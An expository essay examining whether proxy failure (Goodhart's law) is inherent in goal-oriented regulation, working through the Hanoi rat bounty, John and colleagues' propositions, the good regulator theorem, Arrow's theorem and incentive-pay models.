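# The argument that proxy failure is inherent in any goal-oriented regulatory system

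## The claim, its terms and its premises

Proxy failure occurs when a measure becomes a worse guide to the goal it stands for because somebody rewards, punishes or selects on that measure. Most people know the idea as Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Economists, education researchers, biologists and computer scientists have each described versions of it, usually under their own names. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argued that these versions share one mechanism, and that any system that pursues a goal through an imperfect measure is at risk from it. Their opening example, a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi, is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms.

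### The Hanoi rat bounty

In the 1890s the French built modern sewers in Hanoi. Brown rats that had arrived from China on ships and trains settled in them, and French residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. French researchers had recently discovered that rat fleas spread bubonic plague, which had already struck southern China, so the health authorities wanted the rats killed. Vietnamese sewer workers refused the job and went on strike. The historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from colonial archives, described these events to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In 1902 the authorities offered the public a bounty on rats.

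The city first asked for whole rats. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials then realized they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. They switched to paying about a cent for each tail. Vann found about a hundred printed forms listing the daily reported kills in two districts from April to July. The counts began at a few hundred rats a day, but 7,000 to 14,000 soon became common, and the highest passed 20,000. The numbers then fell, and the last form records no kills.

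About three months in, officials found rats without tails outside the city. Villagers had set up rat farms, where they cut off the tails, collected the bounty and let the animals breed. Smugglers were bringing in more from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

John and colleagues add that when the city cancelled the bounty, people set the now worthless rats free and the population surged. Vann doesn't mention a surge when he tells the story to Gilbert. The difference matters because the surge is the clearest evidence that the bounty left Hanoi worse off than before. The farms and the smuggling show that a tail no longer meant a dead sewer rat, but they don't show how many rats were in the sewers. Nobody could have counted them, because a continuous rat census, as John and colleagues point out, is not feasible in practice.

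### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by rewarding, punishing or selecting others. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, and its goal was a smaller rat population. The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, here the residents who brought in tails. The proxy is the observable output that the regulator uses in place of the goal, here the number of tails.

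John and colleagues fit two dozen cases from five domains into these four roles. Some of them look very unlike Hanoi.

| System | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Tails delivered |
| School testing | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers, schools | Standardized test scores |
| Social media | The company | Entertainment, for instance | Videos and other content | Clicks, time on the platform |
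| Peafowl | Peahens | Fit offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Pregnancy in primates and horses | The mother | Offspring quality | Embryos | A chemical signal |
| Habit formation | Brain circuits that rank possible behaviours | Wellbeing or fitness | Neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals |

Neither a regulator nor an agent has to be conscious. Biologists find it efficient to describe a peahen as if she sought fit offspring, and that is enough for her to have a "goal" in the sense used here, even if she never represents their fitness to herself. A video can be an agent even though it does nothing on its own behalf, because a ranking system that promotes videos by clicks still selects among them. An agent does need more than one way of producing the proxy, and feedback that can favour one way over another.

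A claim of failure also has to specify whose goal suffered. In stacked systems, one level's proxy tends to become the next level's goal. Hanoi had such a system, in which reducing the number of rats was itself a proxy for keeping plague out of the city. Vann told Franceschini that the French eventually found quarantine and other invasive public health measures more effective against plague, though these angered the population. The villagers who farmed rats were meeting their own goals. Vann interprets the affair as Vietnamese people outwitting a colonial state.

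A proxy is imperfect if it ranks some attainable outcomes differently from the goal. Rat tails were an imperfect proxy because people could collect more of them by farming rats than by hunting them in the sewers. Regulatory feedback is any reward, punishment or selection that depends on the proxy score. Optimization pressure is the resulting tendency for scores to rise by whatever route is easiest. A counterforce is anything that limits the resulting divergence between proxy and goal, such as competition that puts regulators at a disadvantage if they use bad measures.

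John and colleagues apply the term proxy failure to any divergence of the proxy from the goal under this pressure, whether partial or complete. They model the term on "market failure", which does not imply that a market has stopped working altogether. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) addresses the narrower case of overoptimization, where people push a metric so far that further optimization is ineffective or harmful.

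This definition is so broad that two kinds of damage need separate names. Erosion is a fall in the correlation between proxy and goal, while goal decline is a fall in the goal itself as agents push the proxy up. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. In it, three catchers kill 10, 20 and 30 sewer rats in a week, and then discover that they can farm rats.

| What the catchers do | Tails delivered | Sewer rats killed | Correlation |
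|---|---|---|---|
| All three hunt honestly | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 1 |
| Each adds ten farmed tails | 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30 | 1 |
| The weakest hunter adds forty farmed tails | 50, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | −0.65 |
| The weakest hunter farms fifty tails and stops hunting | 50, 20, 30 | 0, 20, 30 | −0.79 |

The second row shows inflation without erosion. The tail count has gone up by half though no more rats have died, but the tails still rank the catchers correctly, so an official can still use them to tell who hunts best. An official who reads the weekly total as a count of dead rats is badly misled, and the Hanoi forms recorded daily totals. The third row shows erosion without goal decline, because the tails now rank the catchers almost backwards but as many sewer rats die as before. The goal suffers only in the fourth row, where 50 rats die instead of 60. That is still better than having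 no bounty and no hunters, provided the farmer's rats stay on the farm. A claim of goal decline therefore always depends on a comparison, which is often left unstated.

### From "tend to collapse" to "inherent risk"

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart said that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Steele's *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (1999) explains that such regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. A government that starts using one to set policy may change the institutions that sustained it, so the regularity can collapse without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant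 note that later writers have read the law much more widely.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came closer to the present claim at about the same time. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in May 1974, and a journal printed it in 1979. He argued that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it tracks. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores became the aim of teaching, he expected the tests to lose their value as indicators and to distort education. The harm to the measure and the harm to what it measures correspond roughly to erosion and goal decline, respectively.

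The version usually quoted came later. Writing in 1997 about audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern sharpened a formulation by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's sliding scale, so the claim reads like a law without exceptions rather than a tendency.

Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn, worded the claim most strongly in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), a preprint first posted in 2018. Nichols and Berliner had already used "inevitable corruption" in the title of a 2005 report on high-stakes school testing. Braganza wrote that any competition in service of an abstract societal goal must "by necessity" rely on proxies, and that every such proxy becomes a target for the competitors.

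His model is milder than his title. He simulated agents, for instance research laboratories, that compete on a proxy. Each chooses how much effort to make, and each follows a practice that contributes in some mixture to the proxy and to the societal goal. Agents who lose the competition risk professional death, and offspring of the winners take their places. Agents also feel some moral pull towards the goal. Braganza expressed the quality of the proxy as the angle *ga* between a proxy axis and a goal axis, with the proxy's incorruptible information about the goal given by

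*i* = cos(*ga*).

At 0° the proxy is perfect and *i* is 1. At 90° *i* is 0, and a practice devoted wholly to the proxy does nothing for the goal. Beyond 90° it does harm. In the simulations, the population approached a fairly stable level short of total corruption, which depended on *i* and on the strength of the moral motive. Braganza also supposed that the angle is below 90° in most real cases, so even a fully corrupted practice still serves the goal to some extent. "Inevitable corruption" was therefore compatible from the start with a measure that remains useful. When the work appeared in a journal in 2022, the title no longer included the word "inevitable".

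Two other lines of research had meanwhile suggested that proxies can fail without human scheming. Work on machine learning showed that a program can exploit a badly chosen objective without any intent. In 2020 the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig argued that the same thing happens in nature, for example when an embryo produces a hormone that mimics the signal its mother's body uses to judge whether it is viable. Braganza recalled in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that it was an article by two Harvard ecologists that really caught his interest. He then wrote the general statement of the argument with McCoy, the computational neuroscientist Yohan John and Leigh Caldwell, who works on cognitive economics. It went online in June 2023 and came out in print the next year, with commentaries from other researchers.

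The 2023 paper's subtitle calls proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems", which is weaker wording than the "inevitable" corruption of the 2018 preprint. The argument itself changed less, because the preprint already included a model in which corruption levels off.

### Three propositions and two conditions

John and colleagues set out the core of their account in three propositions, here in paraphrase.

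- A. A system that regulates towards a goal will typically do so through one or more proxies.
- B. Once feedback depends on a proxy, there is a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- C. Proxy and goal do come apart wherever nothing in the system offsets or contains that pressure.

Proposition A rests on the premise that every regulator is constrained in what it can observe, what it can predict and how it chooses. The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions.

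B is the theory's central premise. The pressure it describes is a disposition, so it can be present without anything moving, just as books press down on a shelf that holds them up. B could therefore be true of a measure that has tracked its goal perfectly for fifty years, if something has counteracted the pressure all that time. This makes B hard to test on its own. Without an independent way to find out which forces were at work, an observer can attribute any divergence to the pressure and any lack of it to a counterforce.

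They argue that the pressure arises whenever two conditions hold. The first is that feedback has consequences. If Hanoi had counted rat tails without paying for them, no one would have farmed rats. Many commentators add that higher stakes increase the pressure.

The second condition is that the system be "sufficiently complex", by which John and colleagues mean that many causal paths lead to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal, or the other way round. They sort causes into those that promote only the goal, those that promote only the proxy, and those that promote both. In Hanoi, killing sewer rats promoted both, since each kill removed a rat and produced a tail. Farming and smuggling promoted only the proxy. Blocking the pipes by which rats got in and out would have helped with the goal but earned no one any money. A regulator who rewards the proxy hopes to encourage the causes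 that serve both, but the reward tends to cause a shift towards the proxy-only causes, possibly at the expense of the goal-only ones. John and colleagues note that Hanoi was worse than the case in the standard diagram, because breeding rats harmed the goal directly as well as diverting effort from it.

Complexity could make this divergence more likely because a complicated system has more ways to go wrong, and a regulator has less hope of tracing every possible action to all of its consequences. Agents need only one action that raises the proxy with little effort, and if they are passive, random variation and selection will eventually produce one. This is plausible, but John and colleagues concede that the link between causal complexity and divergence "remains to be rigorously tested". They also say it is unclear what a formal model of their unified mechanism would look like. There are good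 formal models of proxy failure within single disciplines, but the general version is a verbal argument.

Real agents have several aims at once. A teacher, for example, may want both high scores and pupils who can read. John and colleagues count only the drive towards the proxy as pressure, and treat every other aim of the agent as a constraint on it. Ordinary professional pride therefore counts as a constraint. This modelling choice keeps the scheme simple enough to cover both embryos and teachers.

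### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The regulator has limited information. It cannot observe its goal fully, so it gives feedback on an imperfect proxy.
2. The feedback matters to the agents, or decides which of them persist, so proxy scores tend to rise by the cheapest available route.
3. Some routes to a higher score are partly independent of the goal, and some of these are cheap.
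4. Therefore agents shift towards those routes, and the correlation between proxy and goal erodes.

Each premise can fail separately. The first fails if the regulator can directly observe whether its goal has been met, as a landlord can see whether the rent has arrived. The second fails if the score has no consequences. The third fails if the only way to raise the score is to serve the goal, as with the unfakeable signals that biologists call "indices".

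The remark about cost in the third premise matters because nobody has reason to take an alternative route that is harder than honest work. If rats had been slow and difficult to breed, the tail bounty might have worked tolerably well with the same imperfect proxy. John and colleagues write cautiously that actions that serve only the proxy "often seem to be cheaper" for agents, citing Hanoi and a study of scientific practice. That "often" is an empirical claim, which could not follow from any definition of a proxy.

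Step 4 also does not quite follow from the other three as they stand. One gap is that there may be a counterforce, and proposition C closes it by adding a proviso. The other is that if all agents exploit the independent routes to the same extent, scores inflate but the correlation across agents does not change (the second row of the rat-catcher table). John and colleagues also note that some proxies may stay informative while they inflate. Erosion in this sense requires agents to differ in how far they exploit the independent routes, which they very often will. For example, presumably only some villagers had room for a rat farm.

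### How much follows

People who cite Goodhart's law can mean any of four claims, some much stronger than others. John and colleagues assert some of them and deny one.

The weakest is that a pressure exists. They assert this without reservation for every case that meets their two conditions.

They also claim that the correlation erodes, subject to the proviso in C that nothing counterbalances the pressure. Their looser statements sometimes omit this proviso. Commenting on Hanoi, for example, they write that once the measure becomes the target, its correlation with the goal decreases and in extreme cases disappears. Read alone, that statement implies that erosion is automatic.

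The third claim is that the goal declines. John and colleagues report this in particular cases, including Hanoi and drug addiction, where drugs act directly on the brain's signals of value and the rest of a person's life suffers. They do not claim that it happens in general. The third claim can be true when the second is false, so it is not strictly a stronger version of the second. For example, if all three catchers hunted half as much and made up the difference with equal numbers of farmed tails, the tail counts would still rank them perfectly, but the number of dead rats would fall by half. The four claims are ordered by how much damage each implies.

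John and colleagues explicitly deny the strongest form of the claim, that proxy failure is unavoidable. They write that the pressure toward it "does not guarantee failure", and much of their article is about what keeps that pressure in check. When the University of Bonn interviewer asked Braganza whether the law is universal, he likewise said that the pressure is general but need not make the measure useless. He did call the use of proxies "simply unavoidable" in that interview. It is easy to mistake this for a claim that their failure is unavoidable, especially after reading popular versions of the law. John and colleagues also say, in a corollary to their propositions, that proxy failure is ubiquitous in natural and artificial systems, but this is a claim about how often it happens and is compatible with many proxies continuing to work well.

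### Three readings of the claim

The claim that proxy failure is inherent in goal-oriented regulation could be any of three kinds of statement, and each reading has some support in what the proponents have written.

The claim could be true by definition. An imperfect proxy ranks some attainable outcomes differently from the goal, so a sufficiently thorough search for high scores might inevitably reach outcomes on which the two rankings disagree. Braganza came close to this reading when he told his interviewer that the objective function of an AI system is "by definition" a proxy for what people really want from it. On this reading, no evidence could count against the claim, but it also couldn't be used to predict anything about a particular school or market.

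The claim could be an empirical generalization that regulators who reward proxies mostly see them degrade. The word "ubiquitous" and the list of two dozen cases suggest this reading. Evidence could refute the claim read this way, but the list can't settle it because it contains only examples of failure. John and colleagues took most of them from earlier writers who had described something like Goodhart's law, and added some of their own, such as addiction and the race of newborn marsupials to their mother's teats. Testing the claim would require a set of proxies that nobody had picked for having failed.

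The claim could also be read as a conditional, as in Propositions B and C. If information is limited, feedback has consequences, there are easy ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, and no counterforce is strong enough, then proxy and goal diverge. This reading is compatible with any number of proxies that never fail, as long as each case lacks at least one of the conditions. It also raises the question of which condition a regulator might be able to remove.

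## Why a regulator must work through an imperfect proxy

The argument's first premise is that a regulator can rarely observe its goal directly. A city counts rat tails, for example, because it cannot see how many rats live in its sewers or who killed the missing ones. John and colleagues attribute this difficulty to three limits, which they call legibility, prediction and the need to choose. They hold that these limits shape every regulator, because anything that makes decisions is physical and therefore finite. Some of the limits support the premise much more than others, and the need to choose adds very little.

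### Legibility

The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James Scott, who studied how states simplify the societies they govern so that officials can read them. A goal is legible if the regulator has the senses, instruments and computing power to observe how far agents have met it. Many goals are not legible. For example, a peahen cannot inspect a male's genes, and a ministry cannot directly observe what schoolchildren understand.

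A regulator needs to know whom to reward as well as whether the goal is being met. John and colleagues note that Hanoi could not have paid individual catchers on the basis of a rat census, even a continuous one. Suppose the city had paid one cent for each rat by which the population fell, divided equally among 1,000 catchers. A catcher who killed one more rat would have earned a thousandth of a cent. He would have earned the same amount for each rat somebody else killed, even if he stayed at home, which is the free-rider problem. The census would therefore have given catchers almost no incentive, even though it measured the goal perfectly. Tails were a less accurate measure of the rat population, but the city could pay each catcher for the ones he handed in.

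Credit is easier to assign when there are few agents. A householder who hires one rat catcher can judge him by whether the rats are gone, with some allowance for luck.

Limited resources also restrict what a regulator can observe. Braganza noted in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) that a standardized test has room for only so many questions and a journal can ask only so many reviewers. Sometimes a better measure exists and people use the easier one anyway. Browning and Veit, commenting on the article by John and colleagues, observed that researchers typically judge animal welfare by chemical markers of stress such as cortisol, although these can indicate pleasant excitement as well as fear. They wanted more complicated measures that would capture the animal's emotional state. Such a limit is partly due to budget and effort, so it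 gives less reason to call an imperfect proxy inevitable.

### Prediction

Many goals lie partly in the future. A peahen's "goal" is offspring that survive and breed, and a school's is knowledge that its pupils will still have years later. The regulator has to give feedback before anyone knows the outcome. Braganza gives the example of a scientific journal, whose editors would ideally know whether other researchers will be able to replicate a finding before they accept the paper.

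John and colleagues write that a perfect proxy in a complex biological or social system implies a "Laplacian demon", a model that can predict any future state of the world from anything an agent might do. The name comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and could calculate the future. They add that a regulator's model can reflect only a finite set of circumstances, such as the environment in which a species evolved. Infinitely many others are possible, and in some of them the proxy may no longer track the goal. For example, natural selection could not have adapted the brain's dopamine system to every drug that people would later take.

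A proxy can be perfect without a demon's foresight, however, because it only has to rank the attainable outcomes in the same order as the goal does. If nobody had been able to breed or smuggle rats, and every tail had come from a dead sewer rat, counting tails would have ranked the catchers correctly whatever else happened in Hanoi that year. The proxy would have been safe even without foresight, which would only have helped officials find that out in advance.

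A regulator can also sometimes wait. A research funder could hold back part of a grant until another laboratory had repeated the experiment, so that it could observe whether the result held up instead of predicting it. Waiting has drawbacks, since researchers need salaries in the meantime, and feedback that takes a generation to arrive comes too late to guide the people whose work it assesses. The infinite number of possible environments does not determine how likely a regulator is to meet one in which its proxy fails, and it is this likelihood that matters.

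The more modest limit that remains is hard to dispute. If a regulator must act now toward a goal that takes years to reach, it has to rely on some early sign of progress, and nobody can guarantee that the sign will keep tracking the goal.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

When John and colleagues introduce the Laplacian demon, they cite a well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, claimed to have shown that regulating a system requires modelling it. If that were true, a perfect regulator of a society would presumably need a perfect model of the society, which no finite regulator has.

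Their proof concerns a system in some state *S*, a regulator that responds with an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both:

*Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*).

For a heating system, *S* might be the weather, *R* the setting of the boiler and *Z* the temperature of the room. The regulator sees *S* exactly, and may respond to it by a fixed rule or partly at random. It counts as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

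*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome occurs every time.

The theorem states that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum responds to each state in one fixed way. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a state with an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes with one that leads to *z*₂. Always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator cannot have been optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose randomly only between actions with the same outcome, and it can drop that randomness without raising the entropy.

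*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case with three equally likely states. In one state, the regulator picks at random between two actions, so one outcome has a probability of 5/6 and the other 1/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always takes the action that leads to the more likely outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

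Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". This is a weak sense of "model". *A straightforward explanation* points out that if the best response is the same in every state, a regulator that always does the same thing satisfies the theorem, and it would be odd to call that a model of anything. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding in the ordinary sense, as in an example the post borrows from Daniel Scholten of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F (177°C).

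Even the "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong, since they conceded that some regulators are just as successful without being models, and dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish the claim in its title. They add that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform their tasks with apparently no model.

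Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates in response to what it senses. The theorem needs few assumptions, but the observer attributes this model of the environment to the agent, and the model may be trivial.

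Another dispute is whether the theorem covers feedback. In the comments on *A straightforward explanation*, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat falls outside it, because the thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is *Z*, and not the weather. Others replied that one can divide time into short steps and apply the theorem's diagram to each. Conant and Ashby had claimed that their result covers regulators that respond to errors, though they thought such regulators inferior. A cow that made extra heat only after its blood had cooled would always be slightly late, whereas one that feels cold air on its skin can act before its blood cools. Control theorists have a related result for feedback, the internal model principle, but the explanatory post *The internal model principle* describes its usual statement as a sentence "where every word needs a footnote".

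The thermostat is a useful case for the premise, whichever side is right about the diagram. It keeps a room comfortable without predicting anything, because it corrects each error after the error appears. It needs no information about the weather or the boiler's heat output. Where errors show up quickly and are easy to reverse, a regulator can work with very little prediction. But a thermostat still works through a proxy. Strictly speaking, as Kennaway remarks, it controls the temperature of its own sensor. If the sensor hangs in direct sunlight, the room may stay cold.

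The good regulator theorem gives the prediction limit almost no support. Conant and Ashby did not discuss proxies or a Laplacian demon. They assumed that the regulator has full information about the system, so their result cannot show how well a regulator would do without it. Their mapping may also group all the states that require the same response, which means even a perfect regulator might need only a crude picture of the system. They did note that if the frequencies of the system's states change over time, the best mapping will change too, so a regulator that suits one period may not suit the next. This bears on prediction, but it does not show that a perfect proxy requires perfect foresight.

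### Choice and the single scale

John and colleagues argue that a regulator has to be able to pick the better of any two options, and that if it does so consistently, it must be ranking them on a single scale. Consistency includes transitivity, so a regulator that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Braganza had called the need to rank options on one scale "the fundamental reason" for using proxies.

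This reasoning is sound for a finite list of options if the regulator can compare every pair. If each option's score is the number of options it beats, the scores reproduce the ranking. Transitivity alone is not enough. Suppose a ministry prefers one school to another only if the first is better at both mathematics and reading. Its preferences are transitive, but it cannot rank two schools when one is better at mathematics and the other is better at reading.

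When options vary continuously, even a complete and transitive ranking may be impossible to represent with numbers on a single scale. A regulator that always puts safety first, and uses speed only to break ties, would need a separate stretch of the number line for every level of safety. If safety varies continuously, there are too many levels for each to have its own stretch. Real regulators distinguish only a limited number of levels, so this exception is mainly of mathematical interest.

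Although the proxy is called a scalar, only the order of its scores matters, so scores of 1, 10 and 500 would serve as well as 1, 2 and 3. The regulator need not calculate the scores, either. John and colleagues allow for an implicit scalar that researchers infer from a set of choices, as economists do with utility. An order is enough for promoting the best candidate, but paying a cent per tail also requires meaningful differences between scores, which transitive choice does not provide.

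None of this makes the scale inaccurate. If officials in Hanoi had known how many sewer rats each catcher killed, that number would have been a perfect scalar for ranking the catchers. Combining several considerations into one number loses information, but if the regulator knows how the goal weighs them, the lost information doesn't affect the ranking. So when the goal is itself a consistent ranking, the proxy's imperfection must come from the limits of legibility and prediction.

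A group's goals may not form a consistent ranking. John and colleagues acknowledge that not all goals fit on a scale, and cite the American economist Kenneth Arrow. If three equally large groups of parents rank three plans for a school, for example, a majority can prefer the first plan to the second, another majority the second to the third, and another the third to the first.

| Parents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
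|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
| Group 2 | Plan B | Plan C | Plan A |
| Group 3 | Plan C | Plan A | Plan B |

Two of three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority preference is circular. Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem extends well beyond majority voting. The usual modern version of his theorem covers rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent collective ranking. No such rule can simultaneously respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options solely by how individuals rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

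If the goal is whatever the parents collectively prefer, any ranking of the three plans will go against a majority somewhere. Officials would face this mismatch even if they knew every parent's ranking, so here the need to choose does cause a problem of its own. But the officials' ranking is an odd kind of imperfect proxy, because there was no consistent collective ranking for it to depart from. Arrow's theorem is more about the difficulty of defining a collective goal than about why measures of one go wrong. It also does not rule out collective goals altogether, since the parents might agree, and the theorem does not cover rules that also compare how strongly they care.

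Commentaries by Sacco and by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues questioned whether regulators have to be consistent. John and colleagues illustrated the point with a person who has one system for seeking fluids and another for seeking carbohydrates. If the two systems rank products differently, and nothing converts one ranking into the other, no single measure of utility covers all the products. John and colleagues maintained that if decisions are consistent, they imply a scalar, but accepted that real systems may not be consistent. When other commentators suggested counting rules of thumb and spoken instructions as proxies, John and colleagues preferred to keep to scalars, partly because scalars connect their account to the mathematics of optimization. That connection is a good reason to model proxies as scalars, but it isn't evidence that every regulator uses one.

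### Goals that a regulator can check

Like landlords, some other regulators can see directly whether they have got what they wanted. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. Anybody can check an entry by multiplying. An entrant may find 89 and 97 by clever mathematics, by trial and error or by copying a rival, and in each case the sponsor gets what the prize was for.

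A win at chess is similar. The rules define checkmate by the position on the board, so an arbiter who has watched the game can see the win directly.

Machine-checked proofs are a harder case. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the goal is a valid proof of a theorem stated in the program's language, acceptance by the program is about as close to the goal as a measure can get. The measure may still be imperfect, because a bug could let an invalid proof through. The typed theorem may also differ from the one the mathematician had in mind, but in that case the goal was not just to prove the typed theorem.

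A defender of the premise can reply that people seldom want factors, checkmates or formal proofs for their own sake. A school chess club may give prizes for wins because it wants its pupils to play well, but pupils can collect wins by seeking out weak opponents. Mathematicians usually hope that a proof will explain something, which a million lines of machine-checked logic may fail to do. This reply is often right, so the exceptions to the premise are narrow.

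This reply, however, replaces the original regulator with another. The arbiter and the chess club have different goals, and a win perfectly measures what the arbiter wants to know even though it is a poor measure of what the club wants. If every exception could be answered by moving to a wider goal, no counterexample could succeed, and a critic could just as freely move to a narrower one.

The move to wider goals also has to stop somewhere. If the club values its pupils' enjoyment for its own sake, that enjoyment is not a proxy for a wider goal, but we still have to ask how well the club can observe it.

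### How far "any" is justified

The "typically" in Proposition A allows for exceptions such as checkable goals. John and colleagues are just as careful when they call proxies "almost inevitable in complex goal-oriented systems". "Complex" excludes the prize for factors. "Typically" and "almost" suit the support for these claims, which consists of examples and plausible reasoning about finite observers. Braganza had gone a little further for competitive social systems, where he thought perfect proxies worth studying only as a "theoretical boundary case". That is reasonable for hospitals and universities, but not for every system with a goal.

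The premise is well founded where the goal is abstract, slow to appear or produced jointly by many agents. These conditions cover schools, hospitals, peahens and most of the other cases John and colleagues list. The premise does not establish how bad the proxies are. A proxy is imperfect if it ranks even one pair of attainable outcomes in the wrong order, so an imperfect proxy with one rare fault might serve its regulator well for decades.

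In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish "open" proxy failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from "closed" failure, in which that pursuit makes it worse. Relying more heavily on a merely poor proxy may bring a regulator closer to its goal, but in closed failure it tends to make the problem worse. Legibility and prediction explain why a proxy is imperfect, and an imperfect proxy is enough for open failure. Closed failure also requires agents to respond to the feedback.

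## How rewards and selection push agents towards the proxy

A school test that covers half of what teachers teach is an incomplete measure even if nobody prepares for it. The measure gets worse when teachers change their lessons because of the test, or when schools that happen to do well on it displace the others. John and colleagues use the same causal diagram to describe both processes.

### Three kinds of action

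The diagram labels the three kinds of cause described earlier. Goal-only actions are c1, shared actions are c2 and proxy-only actions are c3.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that an hour of a teacher's time can have these effects on a class:

| Use of the hour | Label | Test points | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a novel together | c1 | 0 | 3 |
| Practising fractions | c2 | 2 | 2 |
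| Drilling the answer format | c3 | 3 | 0 |

A teacher who wants the class to learn as much as possible will read the novel if nothing depends on the test. If the teacher's pay depends only on test points, reading the novel earns the teacher nothing and drilling earns the most, so the teacher drills and learning falls from 3 to 0.

If drilling yielded only one point, the teacher would practise fractions instead, and learning would fall from 3 to 2. The test would then be hard to game, but the reward would still draw time away from the novel. Limited time is enough to cause that loss. The further loss, from fractions to drilling, happens only if drilling earns points faster than fractions do. If the teacher would otherwise have spent the hour doing nothing, rewarding points would have raised learning from 0 to 2.

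There is little evidence for the extra empirical premise that actions which improve only the proxy take fewer resources. Of the two sources John and colleagues cite, one covers the single case of Hanoi and the other is a 2016 model of scientific research by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath. The model, as Braganza describes it, assumes that some practices will always increase output by compromising on rigour, so it can't be evidence that such practices exist.

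There is a more general reason to expect easy actions that raise only the proxy. The honest ways of raising a score are a subset of all the ways of raising it, so the easiest way overall can never take more effort than the easiest honest way. The two may be the same, but the more ways there are, the more likely it is that the easiest one isn't honest. This fits John and colleagues' hypothesis that complex systems are at greater risk of proxy failure. One of their examples is the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which paid its typists for each keystroke and apparently found them spending their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over.

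How far an agent shifts to actions that raise only the proxy depends on the effort or money needed to gain the next point, not the average per point. A teacher may know a few quick exam tricks, use them up in a week and go back to teaching fractions, so the tricks take only part of the teacher's time. A rat farm can keep producing cheap tails indefinitely, so a villager who owns one has no such reason to go back to hunting rats in the sewers.

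Manheim and Garrabrant classify proxy failures into four types, all of which John and colleagues can relate to their diagram. In the regressional type, choosing candidates by an imperfect measure also selects for whatever else raised their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal type, selection reaches a range of scores where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal type, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when somebody builds so many windmills that they change the wind speeds the plan relied on. In the adversarial type, agents with other aims break it, as the rat farmers did. John and colleagues find it misleading to call only one type causal. The noise in the regressional type and the curve in the extremal type also have causes, which affect proxy and goal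 unequally, and a regulator who acts on a faulty inference changes the world. They also treat the causal and adversarial types as functionally equivalent, since these differ only in how the proxy is raised. A teacher who switches to drilling is an adversarial case, while the other types can occur with passive agents.

### How a moderate reward can help

Economists have studied the same problem as one of designing pay. In a simple version of a model that George Baker published in 2002, a worker puts effort *a*₁ into one task and *a*₂ into another. The employer values both equally but can measure only the first:

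goal = *a*₁ + *a*₂, proxy = *a*₁.

The worker's effort has a cost of ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), so each further unit is more tiring than the last. The employer pays *b* for each unit of the proxy, and the worker chooses the efforts that maximize

*b a*₁ − ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²).

One more unit of the first task earns *b* and costs *a*₁, so the worker stops at *a*₁ = *b*. The second task earns nothing, so *a*₂ = 0. The goal therefore reaches *b* at a cost of *b*²/2, which leaves a surplus of

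*b* − *b*²/2.

The pay itself drops out of the surplus because it only moves money from one party to the other.

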